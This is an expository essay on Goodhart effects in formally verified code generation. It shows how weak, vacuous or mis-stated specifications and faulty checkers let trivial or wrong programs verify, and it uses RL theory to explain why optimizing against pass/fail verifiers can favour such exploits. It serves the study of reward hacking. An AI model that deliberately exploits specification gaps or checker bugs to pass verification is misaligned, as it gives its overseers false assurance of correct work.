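# Goodhart Effects When Optimization Targets a Formally Verified Proxy

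## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written statement of what it should do, with a computer checking the proof. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. Tan (2026) recounts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that for decades even small proofs took a great deal of human effort. Automated reasoning then improved, and engineers verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and several distributed systems. Language models now write verified programs and their proofs.

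A Goodhart effect occurs when people optimize a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the measure improves while the thing they wanted does not. This can happen when someone uses the result of a formal check to choose between programs, or to train the system that writes them. How useful a proof is in that situation depends on exactly what it proves.

### Specifications and proof obligations

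The written statement is the *specification*. For an ordinary routine, it usually consists of a *precondition*, which must hold before the routine runs and typically limits its inputs, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when the routine returns and typically describes the result. The *implementation* is the executable code, and a *verifier* is a program that checks whether the implementation satisfies the specification for all allowed inputs. Much current research uses Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, or Verus, which checks code written in Rust.

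The introductory guide to Dafny has a small example that shows the mechanism. A method takes two integers, x and y, and returns two results: more, which is x + y, and less, which is x − y. Its postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny rejects the method. To accept it, the verifier would have to establish that

x − y < x < x + y for all integers x and y,

and this is false whenever y is zero or negative. If the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, the claim shrinks to the cases where y is positive, where it is true, and Dafny accepts the same code unchanged.

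Such logical claims are called *proof obligations*. The verifier derives them from the text of the program and its specification, then passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. The solver searches for values that would make the obligation false. If it can show that none exist, the obligation holds for every input, even though nobody has run the code.

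*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) defines a specification as a pair of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. A method M satisfies the specification when Q(x, M(x)) is true for every input x that makes P(x) true, regardless of M's other properties.

Loops are harder to verify because the verifier cannot step through them for every possible input. The code therefore needs *proof annotations*, which are hints that connect it to the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches an array from the left for a value x. Its annotations include a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every round. Here, the invariant is that no element before the current position equals x. The verifier must prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that each round preserves it. Ma and colleagues sort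 proof obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions wherever one routine calls another, safety (such as not reading past the end of an array), loop invariants, and termination.

Tests give a much weaker assurance. A programmer who tried the two-integer method with y = 1, 5 and 100 would see it pass each time and would learn nothing about y = 0. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a check sound if every program it accepts is correct. By that definition a test suite is unsound, since it is easy to write a wrong program that passes. Verus is sound relative to the specification, provided that the software it relies on is correct. Verus and Dafny are both incomplete, meaning that they reject some programs that meet their specifications because the solver fails to find the proof, so a rejected program may be wrong or may only need a hint for the solver.

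Lean, the other relevant tool, divides the work differently. A person or an AI system builds the formal proof, using any available automation, and a small *proof checker* called the kernel does nothing but accept or reject each step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that however elaborate or unreliable the automation is, its output must still pass the kernel. Mathematicians use Lean for theorems, and programmers use it for claims about code.

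### What the guarantee depends on

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with fuzzers, tools that feed software many malformed inputs. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it.

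One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes long made the program request that much memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs assumed that this code worked. When a program requested an array of nearly 2^64 bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, and the sum wrapped around to a small number. The program then received a tiny buffer and read far more data into it than would fit.

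These bugs correspond to the specification and the model of the environment, two of the three things any such guarantee depends on. A proof about a program applies to a mathematical description of the code and what it runs on, including the compiler, the runtime and the processor. If the description is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real machine. Silva and colleagues mention that CompCert, a verified C compiler, used a description of the PowerPC processor that put no limit on the width of a number embedded in an instruction, although the real processor has one.

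The third dependency is the soundness of the checker, since a faulty one can accept a false proof. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) notes that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that people have found soundness bugs in both. Lean's kernel is much smaller, which helps, but it also had a soundness bug in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it because the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a reduced version of the problem. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

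That coincidence is alarming, but it also shows why independent checkers help, because an attacker needs a separate flaw in each. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the strictest available procedure for proofs that may be malicious, among which it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The procedure builds the proof in an isolated environment, runs several checkers on it, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even this assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers don't all share a bug, and that no human made a mistake in the trusted statement.

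The last assumption, that the specification is correct, differs in kind from the others. Fixing a bug in a checker makes it reject the false proof, but if the specification is wrong, the proof is still valid and every checker should accept it. The Lean community's guidance on checking proofs warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, without having stated the Riemann hypothesis. An expert has to read the statement and confirm what it means, which can be slow. For the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result at the frontier of mathematics, Tan reports that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

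A proof can connect a program to a specification, or one specification to another, but it cannot show that a specification matches what people intended, because intent is not a formal object. People have to read the specification and judge that for themselves. A textbook on verified algorithms from Princeton University quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The textbook advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which builds confidence that the specification matches the intent but does not prove it.

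### A sorting routine under three specifications

Sorting is a convenient test case because everyone knows what the routine should do. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3.

Suppose the specification requires only that the output be sorted, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no elements out of order, so the verifier will correctly accept it.

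Also requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out an empty list unless the input is empty, but it still allows a routine that returns only zeros. Given 3, 1, 2, that routine returns 0, 0, 0, which has three elements, none larger than the next.

The third specification adds that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, which makes the length requirement redundant. For integers, only the correct output satisfies this specification, because the smallest value has to come first, as often as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows only one output for every permitted input, and by their terms the first two specifications are *weak*. The third can still allow several outputs when the elements aren't integers. If the routine sorts customer records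 by age, for example, two customers of the same age can appear in either order.

Even for integers, the third specification constrains only the returned list, not the running time. Dafny proves that a method terminates, but not that it is fast. A routine that tried every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one would pass, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. If the list holds confidential values, the running time may also reveal something about them to an observer, and a condition that relates only the input list to the output list cannot describe such a leak.

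Real proofs sometimes establish much less than the first of these specifications requires. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a proof about a routine that reorders one list to follow the order of another. The theorem's postcondition is "True", so it establishes only that the routine successfully returns a list when the input lengths are within certain limits. That is useful to know, but a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the same postcondition.

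### When a specification becomes a proxy

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, studied whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people hold. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relationship held. The Bank lifted the controls in 1971. Within two years broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the equation allowed. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the growth to the rule change itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back.

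Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. This led to what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975 (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990). In it, he claimed that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once a government relies on it to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates the idea for optimization in general. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy destroys the statistical relationship between the two.

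A specification is not automatically a proxy in this sense. Suppose a programmer writes a sorting routine and verifies it against the first specification, which requires only sorted output. The specification is poor, but the routine will very probably sort correctly, because that is what the programmer intended and the verifier serves only to catch mistakes.

The specification becomes a proxy when passing the verifier decides which programs survive. This can happen through selection, where a system generates many candidates and keeps one that verifies, or through training, where a model is rewarded for output that verifies and becomes more likely to produce similar output. According to Ma and colleagues, most work that pairs language models with verifiers uses the verifier only to filter or guide a trained model's attempts. This still applies optimization pressure, but less than training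 does. Ma and colleagues instead train models on a score built from the verifier's reports. In their code-generation task, the model must write the implementation from a specification that is "the only statement of what the program is for", so it has no independent information about the goal, unlike the programmer in the sorting example.

A verified program's proof stays valid under any amount of optimization, unlike the equation in monetary policy, which broke down. But optimization can weaken the link between passing the verifier and being a program people want, which usually holds. It holds for the programmer's routine even under the first sorting specification. An automated search that tried the shortest programs first would instead find one that always returns the empty list, which passes the verifier but doesn't sort the input.

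## Specifications that allow unwanted behavior

The routine that always returns an empty list passes the verifier because the specification permits its output. To see what else a specification permits, take an input x that satisfies the precondition, and let

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

be the set of outputs that make the postcondition Q true. This definition comes from Silva and colleagues. A proof that a program meets its specification guarantees that its output for x is somewhere in A(x), and nothing about where.

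Let I(x) be the set of outputs that the people who wanted the program would accept. The *specification gap* at x is the set of outputs in A(x) but not in I(x). For a sorting routine and the list [3, 1, 2], I(x) contains only [1, 2, 3]. If the specification requires only that the output be sorted, A(x) contains every sorted list of integers, so the gap is infinite. It includes [], [0, 0, 0] and [5, 80, 900]. A formula defines A(x), but for most programs nobody has worked out I(x) in full.

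The opposite mistake is to write a specification that forbids outputs people would accept. This usually wastes time but does little harm, because a correct program fails to verify and somebody has to find out why.

### Four classes of specification

Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the size of A(x). A specification is *strong* if at least one input satisfies the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. It is *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input, and *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some permitted input. It is *vacuous* if no input satisfies the precondition. The definitions assume that a program always returns the same output for the same input, so they don't cover randomized algorithms.

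Variations on the sorting specification, for lists of integers, fall into all four classes:

| What the specification requires | Permitted outputs for 3, 1, 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted output | Every sorted list | Weak |
| Sorted output of the same length as the input | Every sorted list of three integers | Weak |
| Sorted output with the same elements as the input | 1, 2, 3 | Strong |
| Output in descending order with the same elements | 3, 2, 1 | Strong |
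| Sorted output identical to the input | None | Infeasible |
| Sorted output, but only for inputs with a negative length | Not a permitted input | Vacuous |

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement that a program's output be both sorted and identical to its input as an example of a specification that is too strict. A program can meet it for the list 1, 2, 3 but not for 3, 1, 2, so no program can be verified against it, and a developer may waste days looking for the fault in the code.

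A vacuous specification has the opposite effect. Because it permits no inputs, every program that terminates meets it. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that a postcondition that is always true has the same result, although the scheme above counts it as an extreme case of weakness. Goldweber and colleagues cite a real example, a verified smart contract that the crypto lender Notional Finance had in use. In January 2022 the company found that the contract allowed double spending. Part of the specification was vacuous, so a faulty implementation could pass verification.

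### Certificates of strength and weakness

Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to determine whether a specification is strong or weak, using evidence that anyone can recheck by running Dafny.

For strength, it writes a short extra method called a harness. The harness takes two copies of an input, requires that both satisfy the precondition and that they are equal, and calls the original method once on each. Its postcondition is that the two results are equal. This looks trivial, because the same code run twice on the same input will return the same thing. But when Dafny checks a call, it uses only the precondition and postcondition of the method being called and ignores the code inside. All it has to work with is that both results belong to A(x). To accept the harness it must therefore prove that

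if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

for every permitted x and all y₁ and y₂. If Dafny succeeds, A(x) never has more than one member. It also has at least one, because the original method verifies and its own output is in the set.

A vacuous precondition, one that no input satisfies, could make a certificate uninformative, because a claim about all permitted inputs is true when there are none. DafnyCert therefore has Dafny try to prove "false" at the end of the harness and rejects the certificate if the proof succeeds. This check catches many vacuous specifications but not necessarily all, because Dafny can miss a contradiction.

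A harness that fails to verify does not prove that the specification allows unwanted behavior. One method in the study adds up neighboring elements of a list, and its specification fixes the length of the result and every element. Dafny still rejected the harness until it included a hint that lists with the same elements in the same order are equal.

Showing that a specification is weak therefore requires a second program that verifies against the unchanged specification and a permitted input on which the two programs return different results. Both results are in A(x) for that input, so A(x) has at least two members. DafnyCert looks for the second program by *mutation*. It makes small changes to the original code, such as replacing a number or swapping two elements, and keeps the versions that still verify. It then runs them alongside the original on up to 200 generated inputs, because many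 of the surviving changes don't affect what the program does.

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, translated programming puzzles from LeetCode into Dafny, and the specification for one of them requires very little. The puzzle gives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and asks for the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can get from the floor to the top. The precondition requires at least one rung, positive, increasing heights, and a longest step of at least 1. The postcondition requires only that the result is not negative.

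The original code goes up the ladder and adds up the rungs needed wherever a gap is too wide. DafnyCert replaced this with one line that sets the result to 0, and Dafny accepted it. The two programs differ on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The climber needs a new rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original returns 462, while the replacement returns 0. Dafny would also accept a program that returned 7, although the benchmark had labeled this specification strong.

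In a random sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, Silva and colleagues certified 431 specifications as weak. Replacing the whole method body with default values was enough to expose 69% of them. A model rewarded for passing the verifier would not need a sophisticated strategy to exploit specifications like these.

### How common weak specifications are

The full study covered 3,910 verified methods, 3,692 from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of small tasks that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had solved in Dafny. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of them automatically. The researchers completed four more by hand and gave the remaining 336 to a Claude agent. Each of the agent's certificates had to pass a validator that checks that the method and its specification are unaltered and that the certificate assumes nothing without proof, so nobody had to trust the agent. Of the specifications,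 3,323 (85%) were weak and 587 were strong.

The certificates overturned the benchmarks' labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. Some of these disagreements arise because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, which may contain several methods. But among its files with just one method, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong are weak. The labels in Dafny-Synthesis, which people assigned, were more accurate. The certificates overturned 20 of those 218 labels, 19 of which had marked a weak specification as strong.

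The 85% figure is a poor guide to verified software in general, because it mostly reflects how Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark. They had Claude write a detailed specification for each puzzle, but programs with these specifications generally failed to verify. So they had Claude produce a second version that would verify, which they describe as incomplete. Silva and colleagues could study only methods that verify, so they excluded 2,612 that didn't. In Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of the 218 specifications (23%) were weak. That rate is probably closer to what one would find elsewhere, though these are also short, self-contained exercises, and language models wrote them. Silva and colleagues state that their dataset is not industrial code.

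In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) used a more varied collection of 794 Dafny programs, including 17 files from an Amazon encryption library and 34 from a project that models the Ethereum virtual machine. They introduced small faults into the code and checked whether it still verified. On average, a program's specifications caught 82% of the faults. They then picked 24 files at random and spent eight hours checking by hand the changes that still verified in methods with postconditions. They found five weak specifications, four of them written by language models. The fifth, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that left the tree unchanged would pass.

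The rate of five in 24 files is close to the 23% in Dafny-Synthesis, but the sample is very small and both figures are based largely on model-written code. Nobody seems to have a good estimate for the specifications companies rely on.

### Strength is not faithfulness

A certificate of strength shows that a specification allows only one output for each input, but not that anyone wanted that output. In the sorting table, the descending-order specification is as strong as the ascending one, but someone who wanted ascending order will get the wrong answer for almost every list. For those lists, the gap is all of A(x), so any program that verifies must return an unwanted output.

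Silva and colleagues found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that human labelers had called weak but DafnyCert certified as strong. When the researchers compared it with the task description, they found that it determined a single behavior, but not the one described. The labelers had noticed a problem that no certificate of this kind could reveal, because the proof doesn't use the description.

A specification can be weak on purpose. When customers are sorted by age, I(x) has several members if the order of ties doesn't matter. A specification that permits exactly those lists is weak but has no gap. Making it strong would rule out good programs, perhaps including the fastest ones. A certificate of weakness therefore proves a gap only when the task has a single right answer, as the ladder puzzle does.

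Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec, a tool that makes a program's specification stricter and leaves the program unchanged. If the program still verifies against the stricter version, the original specification permitted something that the program doesn't do, and a person has to decide whether that freedom was intended. They found 61 such cases in 14 specifications and judged 13 of them to be intended. Twelve of the 13 concerned descriptions of what an attacker can do, which should be permissive because a proof is stronger if it holds against an attacker with more options.

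### Four kinds of gap

A(x) describes a program's outputs, but people also care about how the program produces them. A proof about the program also relies on the program's environment and on the software that checks the proof. Unwanted programs can therefore pass verification because the specification doesn't fully constrain the outputs, relies on false assumptions about the environment, or omits a property that nobody modeled, or because the checker is faulty. All four problems have occurred in experts' work without an optimizer searching for gaps.

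IronFleet, a verified system written in Dafny, is a well-known case of a specification leaving outputs unconstrained. It keeps several servers in agreement so that they behave like one reliable machine. Clients resend a request when they get no reply, and networks sometimes duplicate messages, so such a system needs to recognize repeated requests and carry out each one exactly once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered system still verified. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to a counter to leave it at any value.

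IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. They didn't think the consistency property they had set out to prove included exactly-once execution, which the application running on top could provide for itself. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect that guarantee from such a system. Both positions are reasonable, and the disagreement shows that even specialists can differ on what a system is intended to guarantee.

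Goldweber and colleagues examined six real verified systems and found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each system. The developers confirmed all ten. In an Amazon library, the specification of the encryption routine allowed it to return a single zero byte for any message. A verified file server's specification allowed some operations to always return an error. The Amazon library's code appeared to be correct, as it was in IronFleet, so the specification bug would have mattered only if someone had later changed the code or written a new version against the same specification.

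A specification can also allow unwanted behavior when its assumptions about the environment are false. The simplest such assumption is a precondition. If a sorting routine's precondition rules out repeated elements, the routine may do anything with the list 2, 1, 2, and an unverified program can still pass it that list. Chapar, another system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, assumed that the network would deliver each message reliably and only once. But it used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated copy of an old update could overwrite newer data.

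One of the six systems in the IronSpec study was QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain network agree even when some are malicious. Its specification assumed that a malicious computer could not copy signatures out of certain messages, although a real one could. Two other mistakes made the specification too permissive, and one of these let the attacker use honest computers' signatures it had never received. The errors offset each other, and the safety proof succeeded.

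Other gaps involve properties that the formal model omits, such as time, secrecy or the use of resources. A stricter postcondition on outputs doesn't close these gaps, and the sorting routine that tries every possible ordering meets a strong specification. Some side effects are easier to handle. In DafnyCert, for example, a method's output includes changes to the memory it may modify. Fonseca and colleagues found that Verdi, a verified system with a similar purpose to IronFleet's, could crash when a server rejoined after missing more than 500,000 requests. The function responsible came from verified code, but it called itself once for each missing entry until it ran out of stack memory, which the proofs didn't model.

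The verified operating system kernel seL4 has a proof that it does not leak secrets, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof holds only for the channels in the model. These include every place where the kernel stores data, but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes.

A faulty checker can accept a program that doesn't meet its specification. This is not strictly a specification gap, but the effect is the same for anyone who relies on the word "verified". IronFleet's build tool had such a bug. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool read the first line of Dafny's report, which listed no errors, and missed the line about the crash. It then declared the program verified, even if the program asserted something false. Lean had a second kernel bug in July 2026, besides the one behind the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.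 Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. The recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs was not vulnerable.

Verification still served these systems well. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their core protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. Bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes in a single year, though those systems were larger and far more widely used. Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that a verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a hole that happens to hide it. When people write code to do a job, this combination arises only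 by bad luck, but an automated search that keeps whatever verifies will keep any buggy code it finds that passes through such a hole.

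## Why optimization moves toward what the specification omits

A search that keeps whatever verifies may end up with a program that slips through a hole in the specification, but it may also end up with one that does what people wanted. The claim that it tends toward the hole needs an argument, which has four premises:

1. A proof establishes that a system meets its specification, and nothing more.
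2. Some behaviors meet the specification but violate the intent.
3. The verifier gives the same verdict to every behavior that meets the specification.
4. Something other than the verifier breaks this tie, and it favors behaviors that violate the intent.

Systems optimized to pass the verifier meet the specification but fail the intent more often than systems optimized for the intent would.

The bugs in lean-zip illustrate the first premise, since they lay outside anything the agents had proved. The ladder puzzle illustrates the second, since a program that always answers 0 passes verification. The third premise holds whenever people turn a verifier into a training signal in the simplest way, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this reward is the same for everything that passes. A model that always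 gives one passing answer therefore gets the same reward as a model that varies its answers across all the passing ones. By the same reasoning, if the specification requires only that the output be sorted, a model that always returns an empty list gets the same reward as one that always sorts its input.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, the fourth. A tie favors neither side, and verification doesn't imply that whatever breaks the tie will favor the gap.

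### What a pass/fail reward does on its own

Here, an output is an *honest pass* if it passes the verifier and does what people wanted, and an *exploit* if it passes but lies in the specification gap. An exploit need not be deliberate, so a program that returns an empty list counts as one even if a search found it by luck.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Training starts from a *base distribution*, base(y), which is the probability that the model produces output y before anyone optimizes it against the verifier. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base:

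J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / base(y) )

Here p(y) is the trained model's probability of producing y, r(y) is the reward for y, and b is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from the base. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the p that makes J as large as possible, define a new distribution

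best(y) = base(y) exp( r(y) / b ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = b log Z + b log( best(y) / base(y) ).

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the base terms cancel, which leaves

J(p) = b log Z − b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / best(y) ).

Only the last sum depends on p. It is another KL divergence, of p from best(y), so it is never negative and equals zero only when p equals best. The best policy is therefore proportional to base(y) exp(r(y)/b). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents this result for language models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it covers rewards from both human preferences and verifiers, because the two differ only in where r comes from.

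With a pass/fail reward, the exponential takes just two values. It is 1 for every output that fails and exp(1/b) for every output that passes, which is about 22,000 when b is 0.1. If y₁ and y₂ both pass, this factor cancels when one divides their probabilities, and so does Z:

best(y₁) / best(y₂) = base(y₁) / base(y₂).

For every positive b, training against the verifier moves probability from failing outputs to passing ones without changing the relative probabilities of the passing ones. As b goes to zero, the probability of failing outputs also goes to zero, and the trained distribution approaches the base distribution conditioned on passing.

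Suppose a base model fails on 90% of its attempts at some task, produces honest passes on 9% and exploits on 1%. The best policy then looks like this:

| Weight of the penalty, b | Fails | Honest passes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the base model) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| About 0.23 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Approaching zero | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Honest passes outnumber exploits nine to one in every row. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about any two outputs with equal rewards in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and add that lowering b doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. In the Bayesian reading, the base distribution is the prior and the evidence is that the output passed. Honest passes and exploits both pass with certainty, so this evidence doesn't change the ratio between them.

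Selection without any training has the same effect. If a system samples from the base model until an output passes the verifier, and keeps that output, its results follow the last row of the table. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this filtered distribution as the ideal target for training, because it is always correct by the verifier's standard and keeps all the variety of the base model's correct answers. It also keeps the exploits, in the same proportion to correct answers as in the base model.

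A weak form of the conclusion holds even if nothing favors exploits over honest passes. Optimizing for the verifier raises exploits from 1% to 10% of cases, while optimizing for the intent would produce none. Anyone who deploys whatever passes should care about that. But honest passes also become ten times as common, so it would be odd to describe this as movement toward what the specification omits. For exploits to gain on honest passes, something other than the pass/fail reward has to favor them.

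### What can break the tie

Cost is the simplest candidate. People rarely want a program at any price, so they subtract something for length, running time or computing effort, or they use a search that tries cheap candidates first. The sorting specifications for lists of integers show how much then depends on the wording. If the price is on running time, the cheapest programs are roughly these:

| What the specification requires | Cheapest program | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
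|---|---|---|
| Sorted output | Return an empty list | Empty list |
| Sorted output of the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sorted output with the same elements as the input | A fast sorting routine | 1, 2, 3 |

Under the last specification, the most economical program is also one that does what was intended. This no longer holds if optimization rewards short code, because some of the shortest sorting routines are slow. A routine that keeps swapping neighbors that are out of order may need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a list of a million elements, while a good routine needs about 20 million. The specification doesn't limit running time, so the slow routine satisfies it, and pressure for short code favors that routine.

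This table is a worked illustration, not an experiment. The closest documented case is the one-line program for the ladder puzzle. Silva and colleagues weren't searching for the simplest program, but a simpler one is hard to imagine.

A small difference in reward can make exploits more likely than honest passes, even if the base model produces honest passes far more often. If an exploit scores d points more than an honest pass because less is deducted from its reward, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest pass by exp(d/b). GX-Chen and colleagues give b = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a difference of 0.005, half a percent of the reward for passing, multiplies the odds by about 148. If honest passes were nine times as likely as exploits under the base model, exploits would be about sixteen times as likely as honest passes under the best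 policy. As b approaches zero, any difference in the deduction moves all the probability to the passing output with the smallest deduction, provided that the base model can produce it.

However, exploiting a gap in the specification doesn't always save much running time. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a Dafny method that should return the largest number in a non-empty array. Its postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element, but doesn't require it to be one of them. The elements can't be negative, so a program that returns their sum would pass. Yet any program that passes has to read the whole array, since an unread element might be larger than the result. Returning the sum saves at most one comparison per element. The gap is infinite, as it is for the weakest sorting specification, but penalizing running time does little to push programs into it.

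Verification can put honest code at a disadvantage, because the optimizer has to supply the proof as well as the program. The original ladder method has a loop with five invariants, and the line that replaced it needs none. A model may therefore write honest code and fail to prove it. Tan reports that on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but completed the proof for only 4.9%. If trivial programs have trivial proofs, honest programs can make up a much smaller share of the programs that verify than of all the programs a model writes. The disadvantage is presumably smaller now, since o3 dates from 2025 and AI agents have since built and proved a whole compression library. It will remain as long as some correct programs are harder to prove than wrong ones.

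Even when a specification fixes the output for every input, rewarding a second objective can push optimization toward behavior the specification omits. Suppose a routine must return true exactly when two passwords match, and people also reward speed. The winning routine stops at the first character that differs, so an attacker can use its running time to work out how many leading characters were right. Nobody intended to reward this leak, but it came with the speed they did reward, and the specification doesn't restrict running time.

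#### Sampling and generalization

The formula above describes the best policy, which real training may never reach. Dymetman notes that some recent training methods drop the penalty, so they may not even be optimizing for that policy. When b is exactly zero, every model that always passes scores equally well, and which one results depends on the course of training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized version of this process, in which each possible outcome has its own adjustable score and training follows the gradient of the average reward. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they show that

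d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Two passing outcomes have the same advantage, so the more common one gains on the other. The model samples it more often and therefore reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still.

This push amplifies whichever individual outcomes start out most likely, whether they are honest passes or exploits, and even if their group is less likely overall. Take the base model that produces 9% honest passes and 1% exploits. If the honest passes are 90 different programs with a probability of 0.1% each, and the exploits are all one program that returns a constant, then that program is ten times as likely as any honest one and gains on all of them. If instead the honest passes are all one standard solution and the exploits are many different programs, training makes the exploits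 less likely. The results are less clear-cut in a real model, because reinforcing one honest program also makes similar ones more likely. The effect also slows as the pass rate approaches 100%, since the advantage of a passing outcome is then almost zero, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is eventually inevitable.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found this favoritism in formal theorem proving. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, reinforced proofs the model was already likely to produce and neglected rare correct ones. The trained model solved some problems in fewer attempts, but did worse than the original model given more samples. Kruszewski and colleagues trained Lean provers with objectives that penalize a model for abandoning correct answers, and the best of these proved more theorems within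 256 attempts than the other methods they tested. In both studies the theorem was fixed and any accepted proof was a good one, so the results show that training favors some accepted proofs over others, but not that it favors exploits.

Dymetman's explanation comes closer to showing why optimization might favor exploits. A model of limited capacity can't always represent the filtered distribution, and then a weak penalty pushes it toward whichever passing outputs it represents easily. His toy model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The model generates each symbol using only the previous one, so it has no record of the first symbol when it generates the last. With b at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying. The filtered distribution would have given about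 49% to the other six passing sequences. With b at 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and his toy model, with 27 possible outputs, is far simpler than a model that writes software.

Still, a program that returns a constant is about as easy to represent as a program can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a related tendency of deep learning, a bias toward simple features that happen to work in training. A vision model trained on photographs of insects on leaves may come to treat the leaves as a sign of an insect. A model trained on thousands of weakly specified tasks might similarly learn to return a default value, because doing so earns the reward on many of them, while solving them as intended requires a different algorithm for each task.

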